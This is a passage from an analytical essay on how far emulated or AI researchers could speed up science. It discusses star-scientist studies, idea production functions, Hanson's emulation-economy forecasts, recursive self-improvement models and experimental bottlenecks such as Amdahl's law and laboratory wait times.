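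The newcomers' papers were also disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. Most of the newcomers had done little work in the subfield before. They addressed its main questions but drew on other literature and seldom built on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control over money or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive.

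These subfields did not stall when they lost their most eminent members, which looks like good evidence for Hanson. But the analysis was designed so that the loss of the star's own papers could not produce the result, so it doesn't measure what those papers would have been worth. The stars were also selected by citations, grants, patents and prizes, so some may have been average thinkers with excellent laboratories. And they had already published their main ideas, which others could still use after they died.

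Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences that work differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are enormous.

The findings also suggest a danger in emulating star scientists. An emulated star would not have to die, and her copies might lead every laboratory in the field. Outsiders who hesitate to challenge one authority might never challenge a thousand copies of her. A field could then have better researchers and still make less progress, unless somebody retired the copies or reserved some funding for people who disagreed with them.

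### When a government dismisses its scientists

In 1933, the new Nazi government began dismissing academics who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Some university departments lost many of their best scientists, while others lost nobody. Because the government did not dismiss people based on the quality of their research, the economist Fabian Waldinger could use the dismissals to study how much scientists depend on one another.

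He found that established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany did not become noticeably less productive when their departments lost excellent colleagues. But doctoral students in mathematics had less successful careers if their departments lost leading professors.

Waldinger found that departments that had lost scientists were still behind decades later, while departments that had lost buildings to Allied bombing had recovered. Losing the most eminent scientists did particular harm because they had attracted other good ones.

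The two studies are compatible. Azoulay and colleagues found that researchers from other fields moved into subfields that had lost their star. A single German department in the 1930s had far fewer people to choose from to replace the scientists it lost. Many of the dismissed scientists also continued their work in Britain or the United States, so Germany's loss was much larger than the world's.

Both studies concern the effect of losing a few exceptional people while the rest of the profession remains, so they don't show what would happen if every researcher became more able at once.

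### Discoveries made twice

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that discoveries depend heavily on existing knowledge. Once the necessary ideas and tools are available, somebody will probably put them together.

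The list is evidence that science rarely depends on one particular person. If Newton had died as a child, Europe would still have had calculus, because Leibniz invented it independently. But Leibniz was also an exceptional mathematician, and a discovery that two exceptional people make independently may be out of reach for everyone else.

The list also leaves out discoveries that nobody made. Suppose a science has many possible discoveries, all equally difficult, and each will have an average of one finder over the next ten years. If people work independently, the number of finders per discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare, unconnected events. On average, 37 percent of the discoveries will have no finder, 37 percent will have one, and 26 percent will have two or more.

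More than a third of the discoveries people could have made would still be missing, but a historian would see only the 63 percent that somebody made. About two in five of those would have more than one discoverer, so the historian might conclude that progress had been inevitable.

Suppose that every researcher becomes twice as likely to make each discovery. The share of discoveries that nobody makes falls from 37 percent to 14 percent, so the number made rises by 37 percent. The number doesn't double, because researchers use much of their extra ability to find the same things again. In practice, researchers publish early and avoid questions that others have answered, which reduces this duplication.

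Real discoveries vary in difficulty. Many people are likely to find the easy ones, while the hardest may go unfound for centuries. Better minds would make the most difference to the hard ones, which are the least likely to appear on a list of simultaneous discoveries. We would therefore expect such lists to be long whether or not much smarter scientists could discover a great deal more.

### Beyond the best human scientists

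All of this evidence comes from people, whose abilities span a limited range. Comparing good mathematicians with brilliant ones can show whether ability still helps at the top of that range, but not whether the benefit continues, levels off or suddenly increases beyond it.

For example, suppose that finding a certain theory requires holding ten ideas in mind at once, and that no human can hold more than six. A study of human scientists would show no benefit from being able to hold six ideas instead of five on this problem, because none of them could find the theory. Yet a mind that could hold ten might find it quickly.

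Intelligence might help people mostly by letting them master the existing literature before they are too old to use it. If so, a mind that had already mastered that literature might gain nothing from being more intelligent, and would have to wait for new results like everyone else.

#### Yudkowsky's case

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that the returns to better thinking could be very large. The paper is mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement to a mind makes the next one easier to find. Part of his evidence is people's large advantage over chimpanzees.

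More ordinary minds might not be a substitute for a better one. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who discussed their moves and voted on them. Kasparov won. He should have had no chance if numbers could easily make up for quality. But the game was close, and he said he had put more effort into it than into any other game he had played. Discussion, and advice from strong young players, had made the crowd much better than its average member.

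Chess also favours one excellent mind more than most sciences do, because a single weak move can lose a game, whereas a successful experiment is just as useful after a hundred failed ones.

#### Hanson's replies

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since at least 1998, when they discussed it on a mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998)). Yudkowsky had written that his forecast of ever-faster progress was pessimistic because it assumed that minds would only get faster, and he asked what would happen if the quality of thought improved too. Hanson replied that it was "not at all clear" how progress was supposed to depend on quality, so there was little to discuss. Yudkowsky answered that once technology can improve intelligence, past human progress is no longer a guide, because each gain contributes to the next.

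Hanson wanted evidence of a measured relationship between better minds and faster progress, but Yudkowsky thought any such measurement would miss the effect he was describing because it came from unimproved humans. This makes Yudkowsky's claim hard to refute, but it also means that past human progress can't provide much support for it.

In the same discussion, Hanson pointed out that progress had become enormously faster over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become any faster. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* records a later version of this argument, in which he attributes the Industrial Revolution mainly to better communication between experts, for instance through scientific societies, rather than to any single invention.

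If he is right, the largest acceleration in modern history came from organising people of much the same intelligence differently. But nobody in the eighteenth century could make scientists smarter, and Finney's 1998 answer still applies. Many things affect the speed of progress, and the fact that one of them was responsible in the past doesn't show that another would have no effect.

#### Many small insights or a few large ones

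Another disagreement is about whether progress comes from many small insights or a few large ones. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson took the history of AI as a sign that progress depends on a great many small insights, which people need years of reading and experience to collect. He described Yudkowsky's view as a belief in "a few big wins".

According to the Open Philanthropy notes, Hanson expects most insights to be small because complex systems such as economies, ecosystems and large programs usually improve through many changes to their details. A new idea also tends to help in only one area. Google's advances in software gave it a big lead in its own industry, but that lead was small compared with the world economy. Hanson thinks intelligence is similarly divided into many modules, which is also why he expects only modest gains from tweaks.

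Being much faster at some kinds of problems can save less time than being somewhat faster at all of them. Suppose that curing a disease requires 1,000 small insights, one after another, and that each takes an ordinary researcher a month. She would need about 83 years. A researcher who is twice as fast at every problem would finish in about 42 years, while one who is ten times as fast at half of them and no faster at the rest would need almost 46.

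A cure might instead depend on a single idea that ordinary researchers would never have, however many of them tried. Science has probably advanced in both ways. General relativity looks more like a large leap, although Einstein needed mathematics that others had developed, while the improvement of crop varieties looks more like many small steps.

Intelligence would still matter even if Hanson is right that most insights are small. A researcher who makes each small step in half the time still progresses twice as fast. His view is a better argument against a sudden takeover than against a large, steady gain from smarter emulations.

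### If every researcher were as good as the best

If employers copy only the most productive people, as Hanson expects, science could have much better researchers without any superhuman minds. The results on Olympiad contestants allow a rough guess at what this might achieve.

If the whole relationship between scores and research were causal, raising an average contestant from 16 points to a perfect 42 would roughly double the expected number of papers and triple the citations. But much of that gain would come from more contestants becoming mathematicians. The same estimates imply that the share with a doctorate in mathematics would rise from 22 to 48 percent. People who were already mathematicians might gain less.

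The contestants were also already exceptional. Most working scientists would never have qualified for the Olympiad, so raising them to the level of a gold medallist would be a much larger change. But citations partly measure who gets attention, and researchers could not all get a larger share of attention if everybody improved.

Lotka's figures suggest a far larger number. In the example with a limit of 100 papers, the average author writes about three, so if every author wrote 100, there would be more than thirty times as many papers.

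But the most productive scientists owe some of their output to large laboratories, talented students, well-chosen collaborators and, in some cases, the luck of entering a field just as it became important. An emulation would have the scientist's knowledge and judgement, but not the laboratory or the luck. Collaborators are especially important. According to *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, earlier work found that scientists published 5 to 8 percent less after an eminent collaborator died. If everyone had such a collaborator, the benefit might be larger than studies of one eminent scientist at a time could detect, or it might disappear because there would be nobody left to lead.

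Neither the factor of two nor the factor of thirty is a forecast. They differ so much mainly because the first is an attempt to isolate the effect of talent, while the second credits a successful career entirely to one brain. Employers could measure the true factor by giving copies of a famous scientist and copies of an unknown one the same laboratory, assistants and problems.

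## How fast could science go with vast numbers of human-level researchers?

There could also be far more emulated researchers than there are human researchers today, since each extra one needs only hardware. How much this would speed up science depends on how the rate of discovery changes with the number of researchers, which economists have tried to measure.

### The idea production function

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that ideas differ from most goods because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which in turn depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

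Economists call the equation that links researchers to discoveries an idea production function. Jones's version is

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the existing stock of ideas, dA/dt is its growth rate, R is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the number of discoveries changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work or because the new recruits are less able. Copying would remove the problem of less able recruits, since the last copy is as good as the first. But it would probably increase duplication, because copies of one mind tend to try the same approaches.

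The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find, as the microscope did for biology. If it is negative, new ideas get harder to find because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones.

Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually measure A by productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They are mostly interested in its percentage growth, and dividing the equation by A gives that growth rate as θ × R^λ × A^−β, where β (beta) is 1 − φ. If β is above zero, a constant number of researchers will produce slower and slower percentage growth. Productivity leaves out discoveries that have no economic use, so the equation is a better guide to progress in technology than in fields such as cosmology.

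### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that later appeared in the *American Economic Review*. For each field, they divided research spending by skilled workers' wages to get an "effective" number of researchers, then compared that number with the field's rate of progress. Less able researchers earn less, so they count for less in this measure.

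The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that each doubling took 18 times as many researchers by the end of that period as in the early 1970s.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Research effort on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but corn yields did not grow any faster. Cotton was a partial exception, since the productivity of cotton research rose by about two-thirds over those 40 years when Bloom and colleagues included research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

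In medicine, drug companies' research effort grew ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved by falling cancer mortality with the number of published clinical trials. They found more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985, but just over one in 2006. But the ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field may become easier for a while before it becomes harder.

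In the American economy as a whole, new fields do not seem to have made up for declining returns in old ones, though in principle they could. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

An OECD essay reviewing the debate found considerable agreement about what the data show. The disagreement is about how to interpret them. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. For example, each chip researcher now contributes a much smaller percentage improvement than in 1971, but adds over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip, because chips now hold so many more.

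Research might also look less productive for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. An article in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may be harder to sell rather than harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on research that only defends their market position. If either explanation is right, emulated researchers might find plenty of good ideas, but the economy would need better ways to use them.

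### The burden of knowledge

Another explanation is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams.

Copying a trained expert would save much of the research time lost to longer training. Suppose a scientist finishes training at 30 and retires at 65. If her field then requires ten more years of study, her successors' working lives shrink from 35 years to 25, a loss of 29 percent. One emulation could do the extra ten years of study before being copied. Divided among 1,000 copies, that is less than four subjective days each.

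The copies would still have to keep up with new work. A thousand times as many researchers, each publishing at today's rate, would produce 1,000 times as many papers, but each researcher could read no more than before. The copies would have to specialise more narrowly or leave more of the literature unread. If a discovery requires one person to understand five fields, someone has to learn all five before they can be copied, and by then their mind may be less flexible.

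It is also unclear how much of the measured decline copying would reverse. Bloom and colleagues measure research spending, which mostly leaves out the growing number of years that researchers study before their first job. Larger teams do raise research spending, but copying would do less to shrink teams than to shorten training, because each copy can still hold only so much knowledge.

### A thousand times as many researchers

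If the number of researchers suddenly rises 1,000-fold, the equation predicts that discoveries come 1,000 times faster at first if λ is 1, and about 32 times faster if it is 0.5. The speed-up does not last, because the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

How soon it fades depends on β. Bloom and colleagues' working paper gives 3.4 for the whole economy, while Jones gives a rounded figure of 3. Both assume λ is 1. Suppose β is 3, productivity was growing by 1.5 percent a year before the extra researchers arrived, and their number then stays constant. The equation gives these results.

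| Years after the increase | Productivity compared with the start | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 33% a year |
| 10 | 7.7 times | 3.3% a year |
| 22 | 10 times | 1.5% a year |

After 22 years, growth is back to its original rate, although there are still 1,000 times as many researchers. Productivity never exceeds ten times what it would have been with the original number. With a β of 3.4, the limit is about 7.6 times.

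In this example, 1,000 times as many researchers raise productivity only tenfold, but the gain comes quickly. At a steady 1.5 percent a year, productivity would take about 150 years to rise that much. With the extra researchers, the first year alone brings as much growth as 85 years at that rate.

More duplication would slow this down without lowering the final level. If λ were 0.5, the historical data would imply a β of about 1.5 instead of 3, because duplication would explain part of the disappointing return on extra researchers. Productivity would still rise tenfold, but it would take 43 years. In the first year, it would rise by 43 percent instead of 258 percent.

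Some fields would gain much more than others. The next table uses the values of β from Bloom and colleagues' working paper, with λ again assumed to be 1.

| Field | Past increase in research effort | β | Eventual gain from 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn seed | 23-fold | 7.2 | 2.6 times |
| Wheat seed | 6-fold | 6.8 | 2.8 times |
| Whole US economy | 23-fold | 3.4 | 7.6 times |
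| Computer chips | 18-fold | 0.2 | 10^15 times |

The figure for chips is absurd, since each transistor would have to be not much bigger than a proton. The equation can fail this badly outside the range of the data because it doesn't include physical limits. The largest increase in research effort in this table is only 23-fold, spread over decades. Bloom and colleagues also expect more duplication when research effort doubles within a year than when it doubles gradually, so a sudden 1,000-fold increase would probably cause more duplication than any increase in their data.

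### When researchers can be manufactured

The example kept the number of researchers constant after the first increase. With emulations, there would be no reason for it to stay constant.

In Jones's model, long-run economic growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which ultimately depends on population growth. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to rising population, and the rest to more education, better allocation of people and resources, and a larger share of people working in research. Those last three can't keep increasing forever, so he warns that growth could slow markedly.

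Emulations could prevent that slowdown, because their numbers could grow as fast as employers could buy hardware. Jones uses bacteria to illustrate exponential growth. Some double every 20 minutes, and with unlimited food a colony could match the mass of the Earth within two days. Emulations could multiply in a similar way, and they could also invent cheaper ways to make more of themselves.

Suppose emulations do all the work, a fixed share of output buys hardware for more of them, and their number at first doubles every ten years. With a β of 3, productivity doubles each time the number of researchers rises eightfold, which takes three doublings, or 30 years. Each emulation then produces twice as much, so the same share of output doubles their number in half the time. The next three doublings take 15 years, and the three after that take seven and a half. The series 30 + 15 + 7½ + … adds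 up to 60 years. This series has the same shape as the speed explosion's, but here every mind could run at human speed and be no smarter than its original.

The series is a simplified calculation, and its acceleration depends on the assumption that twice as many emulations with twice as much equipment always produce twice as much. They may produce less than that if they have to share a fixed amount of land or ore. When their number doubles, the extra ideas eventually raise productivity by about 26 percent. For growth to accelerate, the extra workers and equipment must raise output by at least 59 percent on their own, since 1.26 × 1.59 is about 2. If they raise it by less, growth slows despite the extra ideas.

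In a paper on artificial intelligence and economic growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones derive conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even become explosive. They also warn that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good an economy becomes at everything else.

#### Faster growth without faster discovery

Manufactured workers could speed up growth even if they had no effect on the rate of invention. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) presented a model in which these workers could be either "uploads or AIs". He found that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more.

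A later version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes the change in more detail. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest. Human wages rise because the machines make the remaining work more valuable. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages may fall as fast as the price of computers. Under cautious assumptions, economic growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computers were improving.

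This model takes the pace of technological improvement as given, however many minds there are, so Hanson's result depends on cheap workers rather than a faster supply of ideas. A correspondent on the mailing list suggested a model in which the economy generates its own ideas. Hanson replied that such models produce a wider range of growth rates and that economists agree less about how to build them.

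### An economy that doubles in weeks

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be about 8,000 times as large after a year.

Hanson reaches this forecast in two ways. First, he looks at how long factories today take to produce their own mass in goods. If factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, a shortage of labour would no longer hold the economy back. Second, he extends a historical trend. He divides the past into foraging, farming and industrial eras, each of which grew much faster than the one before. If the next jump were similar, the economy would double in less than a month. The era of emulations might then last only a year or two of calendar time.

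Both arguments are weak. Three eras contain only two jumps in the growth rate, which is very little evidence for the size of a third. And a factory that produces its own mass in a few weeks is not producing another factory. For an economy to double, its mines, power stations and machine-tool makers must double too, and the slowest of them could determine how long that takes.

Hanson himself made a related point in a 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy. According to its notes, he said that economic models sometimes include quantities that could in theory reinforce one another and produce rapid exponential growth, but that this rarely happens in practice. He also thought that large jumps in the rate of innovation had been extremely rare, though he did not find another one implausible in principle.

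Even if the economy did grow this fast, science might not keep pace, because an economy can double its computers and workers without learning anything new. Hanson expects additional inputs to drive a larger share of growth in the emulation economy than they do now, so innovation would matter less, though still greatly.

But if a fixed share of the emulations did research, the number of researchers would double every four weeks too. With a β of 3, productivity would then double every 12 weeks, because doubling productivity takes three doublings of researchers. It would rise about 20-fold in a year, as much as it would in 200 years at 1.5 percent a year. Progress would not slow down, as it did in the earlier example, as long as the number of researchers kept doubling.

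### Does it matter whether they are fast or numerous?

Hanson's claim that speed by itself adds little to growth holds for research only if λ is 1.

Suppose a laboratory has enough hardware to do 1,000 times as much thinking. If it employs 1,000 times as many researchers at human speed and λ is 0.5, discoveries come about 32 times faster. If it keeps the same number of researchers and runs each of them 1,000 times faster, research speeds up 1,000 times, because everyone makes the same discoveries in the same order, only sooner. Adding researchers wastes more effort, because people who start work at the same moment can't learn from each other's results before deciding what to do.

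Running researchers faster could therefore be worth about 30 times as much as running more of them on the same hardware. This is an upper estimate for a λ of 0.5, because it assumes that the researchers never wait for anything in the outside world and stay flexible. If λ is close to 1, the advantage disappears, and Hanson is right. Even if λ is low, he may be right about the whole economy, since he expects most of its growth to come from extra inputs rather than research.

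### Better software on the same hardware

Emulations might increase their numbers without building more computers. If they found a way to run a brain model with half the computing power, the same machines could run twice as many emulations, and the larger workforce could look for further reductions.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of feedback for AI systems that help to improve AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Much of their reasoning also applies to emulations. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay constant.

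Progress by emulations on a fixed amount of hardware would accelerate if φ + λ were greater than 1. Here φ is the direct effect of earlier software improvements on later ones, and λ is the effect of the extra researchers that better software makes possible. If λ is 1 and improving the software is like improving chips, φ would be 0.8 and the total would be 1.8, so progress would accelerate. If improving the software is instead like improving the economy as a whole, φ would be about −2 and the total about −1, so progress would slow down.

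Nobody knows which of these is the best comparison for emulation software. Early brain models would probably be inefficient, so quick efficiency gains would be possible. But programmers who did not understand the brain could not safely leave out much of what its cells do, so those gains might soon end.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much coding tools help them suggest a figure of about 9 percent, although it seems to have been rising. Research could still stall if people, data or computing power for experiments became scarce.

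Progress can also be very fast without feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model of AI research, in which more productive research speeds up progress without necessarily making it self-amplifying, and growing difficulty can end a self-amplifying period. The one-off increase to 1,000 times as many researchers makes progress fast but not self-sustaining. In the model, several organisations that share their improvements can also become self-amplifying together when none could alone. Groups of emulations that kept their software secret might therefore all progress more slowly.

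### Better minds in the same equation

Jones concludes that growth in the quality of researchers probably could not replace growth in their number, because education raises a person's ability to a higher level but does not make it grow forever. If each year of study makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years make her about 2.7 times as productive. The next generation gets only the same benefit from 20 years of study.

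A successful tweak to an emulation would have a similar effect. When λ is 1, a tweak that doubled every researcher's output would have the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, and productivity would eventually be about 26 percent higher than without it. An employer could get the same result by buying twice as much hardware. To keep up with a workforce that doubled every month, engineers would have to double the ability of every mind every month.

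This supports Hanson's view that smarter emulations might make little difference, but only because the equation treats one excellent researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones. It assumes that enough ordinary researchers could eventually find any idea, which would be false for a theory too large for any human to keep in mind at once.

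## What would still take time, however fast the researchers thought?

The idea production function includes the number of researchers but not the laboratories, patients and telescopes they depend on. A million emulated biologists would still have to wait for cell cultures to grow.

### Kelly's objection and Amodei's list

In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*, objects to forecasts of runaway machine intelligence. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and reflecting on it, because the papers don't contain enough of the facts. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years.

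Kelly was arguing against the idea that a superhuman AI would solve everything within days of its creation. He accepts that it would speed up science and ask questions no human would. In a shorter post on The Technium, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistent researchers sometimes beat clever ones because they repeat an experiment until it works. Emulations could be extremely persistent, but each repetition of an experiment would still take them just as long.

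Kelly gives no figures. His argument shows that research needs experiments, but not how many, or how often more thought could replace one.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Events in the outside world don't speed up when researchers think faster, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. Physics also sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

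Chaos limits prediction because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and thinking harder about the old measurements would extend it by less.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He leaves emulation aside because he doubts that even such an AI would achieve it within ten years. But all five limits lie outside the mind doing the research, so they apply to emulations too. An unaltered emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would reach them sooner than Amodei's AI, and would have only human intelligence to find ways around them.

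Amodei rejects both the view that such minds would transform the world in days and the view that they would add very little. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force with no planes left gains little from more pilots.

### Amdahl's law in the laboratory

Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program, also applies to research. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time and becomes n times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times faster.

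For example, a ten-year project might consist of three years of thinking and seven years of everything else. With infinitely fast thinking it would still take seven years, so it would be only 1.43 times faster. If thinking took up nine of the ten years, the project would finish in one year, ten times faster.

Most of that gain comes from the first part of the speed-up. When thinking takes 90 percent of the time, researchers who think ten times faster finish the project 5.3 times as fast. At 1,000 times human speed they finish it 9.9 times as fast, and at a million times human speed, still just under 10 times as fast.

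Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how small the fraction can be. In January 2020, Moderna and its government partners settled the design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Instant design would have shortened those 11 months by less than 1 percent. But the two days of design relied on years of earlier research into related viruses and into ways of getting RNA into cells. Much of that research was thinking, so f is larger if you count those years.

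In a 2018 survey, American scientists with federal grants estimated that they spent 44 percent of their research time on proposals, reports and other administrative requirements. Emulations could write a proposal in minutes but would still have to wait for the funders' decision.

Amdahl's law may even overestimate how much faster thinking would speed up research, because it assumes that equipment is available whenever researchers are ready to use it. In 2025, astronomers requested about nine times as many hours on the James Webb Space Telescope as were available. Faster astronomers could write better requests and learn more from each observation, but the number of telescope hours would stay the same.

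### From proofs to comets

Mathematics would involve the least waiting. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. At a speed-up of 1,000, seven years of thinking would take about two and a half days. Other emulations could check the proof at the same speed-up.

Software would still take time to test. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks suggested allowing a third of a project's time for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. Faster thinkers would work out sooner why a program failed, but they would still have to wait for it to run. On an ordinary computer, that wait would seem 1,000 times longer to a programmer who thought 1,000 times faster than a person.

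Biology is slower still. The bioengineering writer Niko McCarty gives typical times for laboratory work in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei. The table compares some of them with waits in other fields.

| Field | Step | Calendar time | Subjective time at a speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A short test run | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Cell biology | One division of a human cell | About 1 day | 2.7 years |
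| Molecular biology | Cloning a piece of DNA | Up to a week | Up to 19 years |
| Medicine | Moderna's vaccine, from first volunteer to authorisation | 9 months | 750 years |
| Materials | From discovery to market | 10 to 20 years | 10,000 to 20,000 years |
| Particle physics | Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | Nearly 14 years | Nearly 14,000 years |
| Ageing | First survival results from a study of monkeys' diets | 20 years | 20,000 years |
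| Astronomy | One orbit of Halley's comet | About 76 years | 76,000 years |

These waits have different causes. Nobody can hurry the comet, but much of the time between discovering a material and selling it is spent raising money, building factories and satisfying regulators. The American government's Materials Genome Initiative, which drew attention to the 10-to-20-year figure in 2011, aimed to halve that time.

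An emulation would not have to live through these waits. Its owners could pause it when an experiment began and restart it when the results arrived. While paused, it would use no computing power and would not age. A human scientist who starts a 50-year study at 40 will probably not see it finished, but an emulation could resume work at the end with its memory of the original plan intact.

### Running experiments side by side

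Amodei expects powerful AI to give biology 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

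His main example of a discovery that came late is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after they first noticed it. In the 1980s, biologists had seen only a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They had to sequence many more bacteria and viruses, and do several rounds of experiments, to learn what the pattern was for. Better thinkers might have shortened the delay, but they could not have eliminated it.

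Amodei doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. He holds both views because he thinks some experiments must come one after another. More laboratories can run more projects at once, but this doesn't shorten the longest chain of experiments in any project.

Money can shorten some chains of experiments. Suppose a project needs five rounds of experiments, each lasting a month, and every experiment has ten possible results that each call for a different follow-up. Running the rounds in order takes five experiments and five months. A rich laboratory could instead run every possible follow-up at the start and finish in one month, but it would need 11,111 experiments. If its researchers could always narrow the likely results of each experiment down to two, they would need only 31.

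This works only if the later experiments don't need anything the earlier ones produce. A laboratory can't test a drug on a strain of mice it hasn't bred yet.

### Faster organisms and smaller hands

Biologists can also make the experiments themselves faster. McCarty points out that *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories use to copy DNA, divides about every 20 minutes, while another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, divides every 9.4 minutes. Growing a billion cells from one takes about 30 divisions, or ten hours for *E. coli* and under five for *V. natriegens*. Engineers often use heat to speed up corrosion or decay when they test materials. But a scientist who wants to know how human cells respond to a drug over ten years can't replace the cells with a faster-growing bacterium or heat them very much.

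Hanson expects fast emulations to use small robotic bodies to handle objects. Short limbs can move back and forth more quickly than long ones, so a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person's would suit a body about a thousandth of human height, or less than two millimetres tall. To an emulation that size, a human cell would seem about as big as a grape does to a person.

Such bodies could help a lot in biology, where many steps are slow and manual. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A scientist two millimetres tall, working inside the dish, might have noticed the residue on the first day. But she would still wait nearly three subjective years for a cell to divide. She would also find water hard to work with, because surface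 tension can trap a body that small.

### Getting more out of each observation

Perhaps fast thinkers would need fewer experiments because they would learn more from each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Aliens use flickering stars to send a picture of about four million bits to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The next picture arrives ten years later. People use the time to work out the physics of the aliens' universe, and eventually they take control of it. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

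Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

The story fits emulations well because its heroes are human minds that run very fast. But their success is fictional, and they run about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, which is 60 times the maximum Hanson suggests.

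titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, replied that the webcam wouldn't record the necessary facts. A few frames might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates, but after that each new frame adds less. Nothing in the video shows that masses attract one another. In ten seconds, gravity would pull two apples half a metre apart towards each other by a few billionths of a metre, far less than a light breeze would move them. (titotal's own figure is smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, which makes no difference to the argument.) To measure the attraction between objects in a room, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance that he shielded from draughts.

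titotal is right about the webcam, but emulated scientists would start with every published measurement. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The discrepancy is about a hundredth of a degree per century. Einstein explained it in 1915, so an important clue to general relativity had been in print for 56 years. Faster thinkers might have used it much sooner, though Einstein also relied on ideas from the intervening years, some of which came from new experiments.

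In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described problems with similar properties of the blood in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two sets of papers hardly mentioned each other. From his reading, he suggested fish oil as a treatment, but finding out whether it worked required testing it in people. A small trial later found that it helped some patients.

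#### Choosing the right experiment

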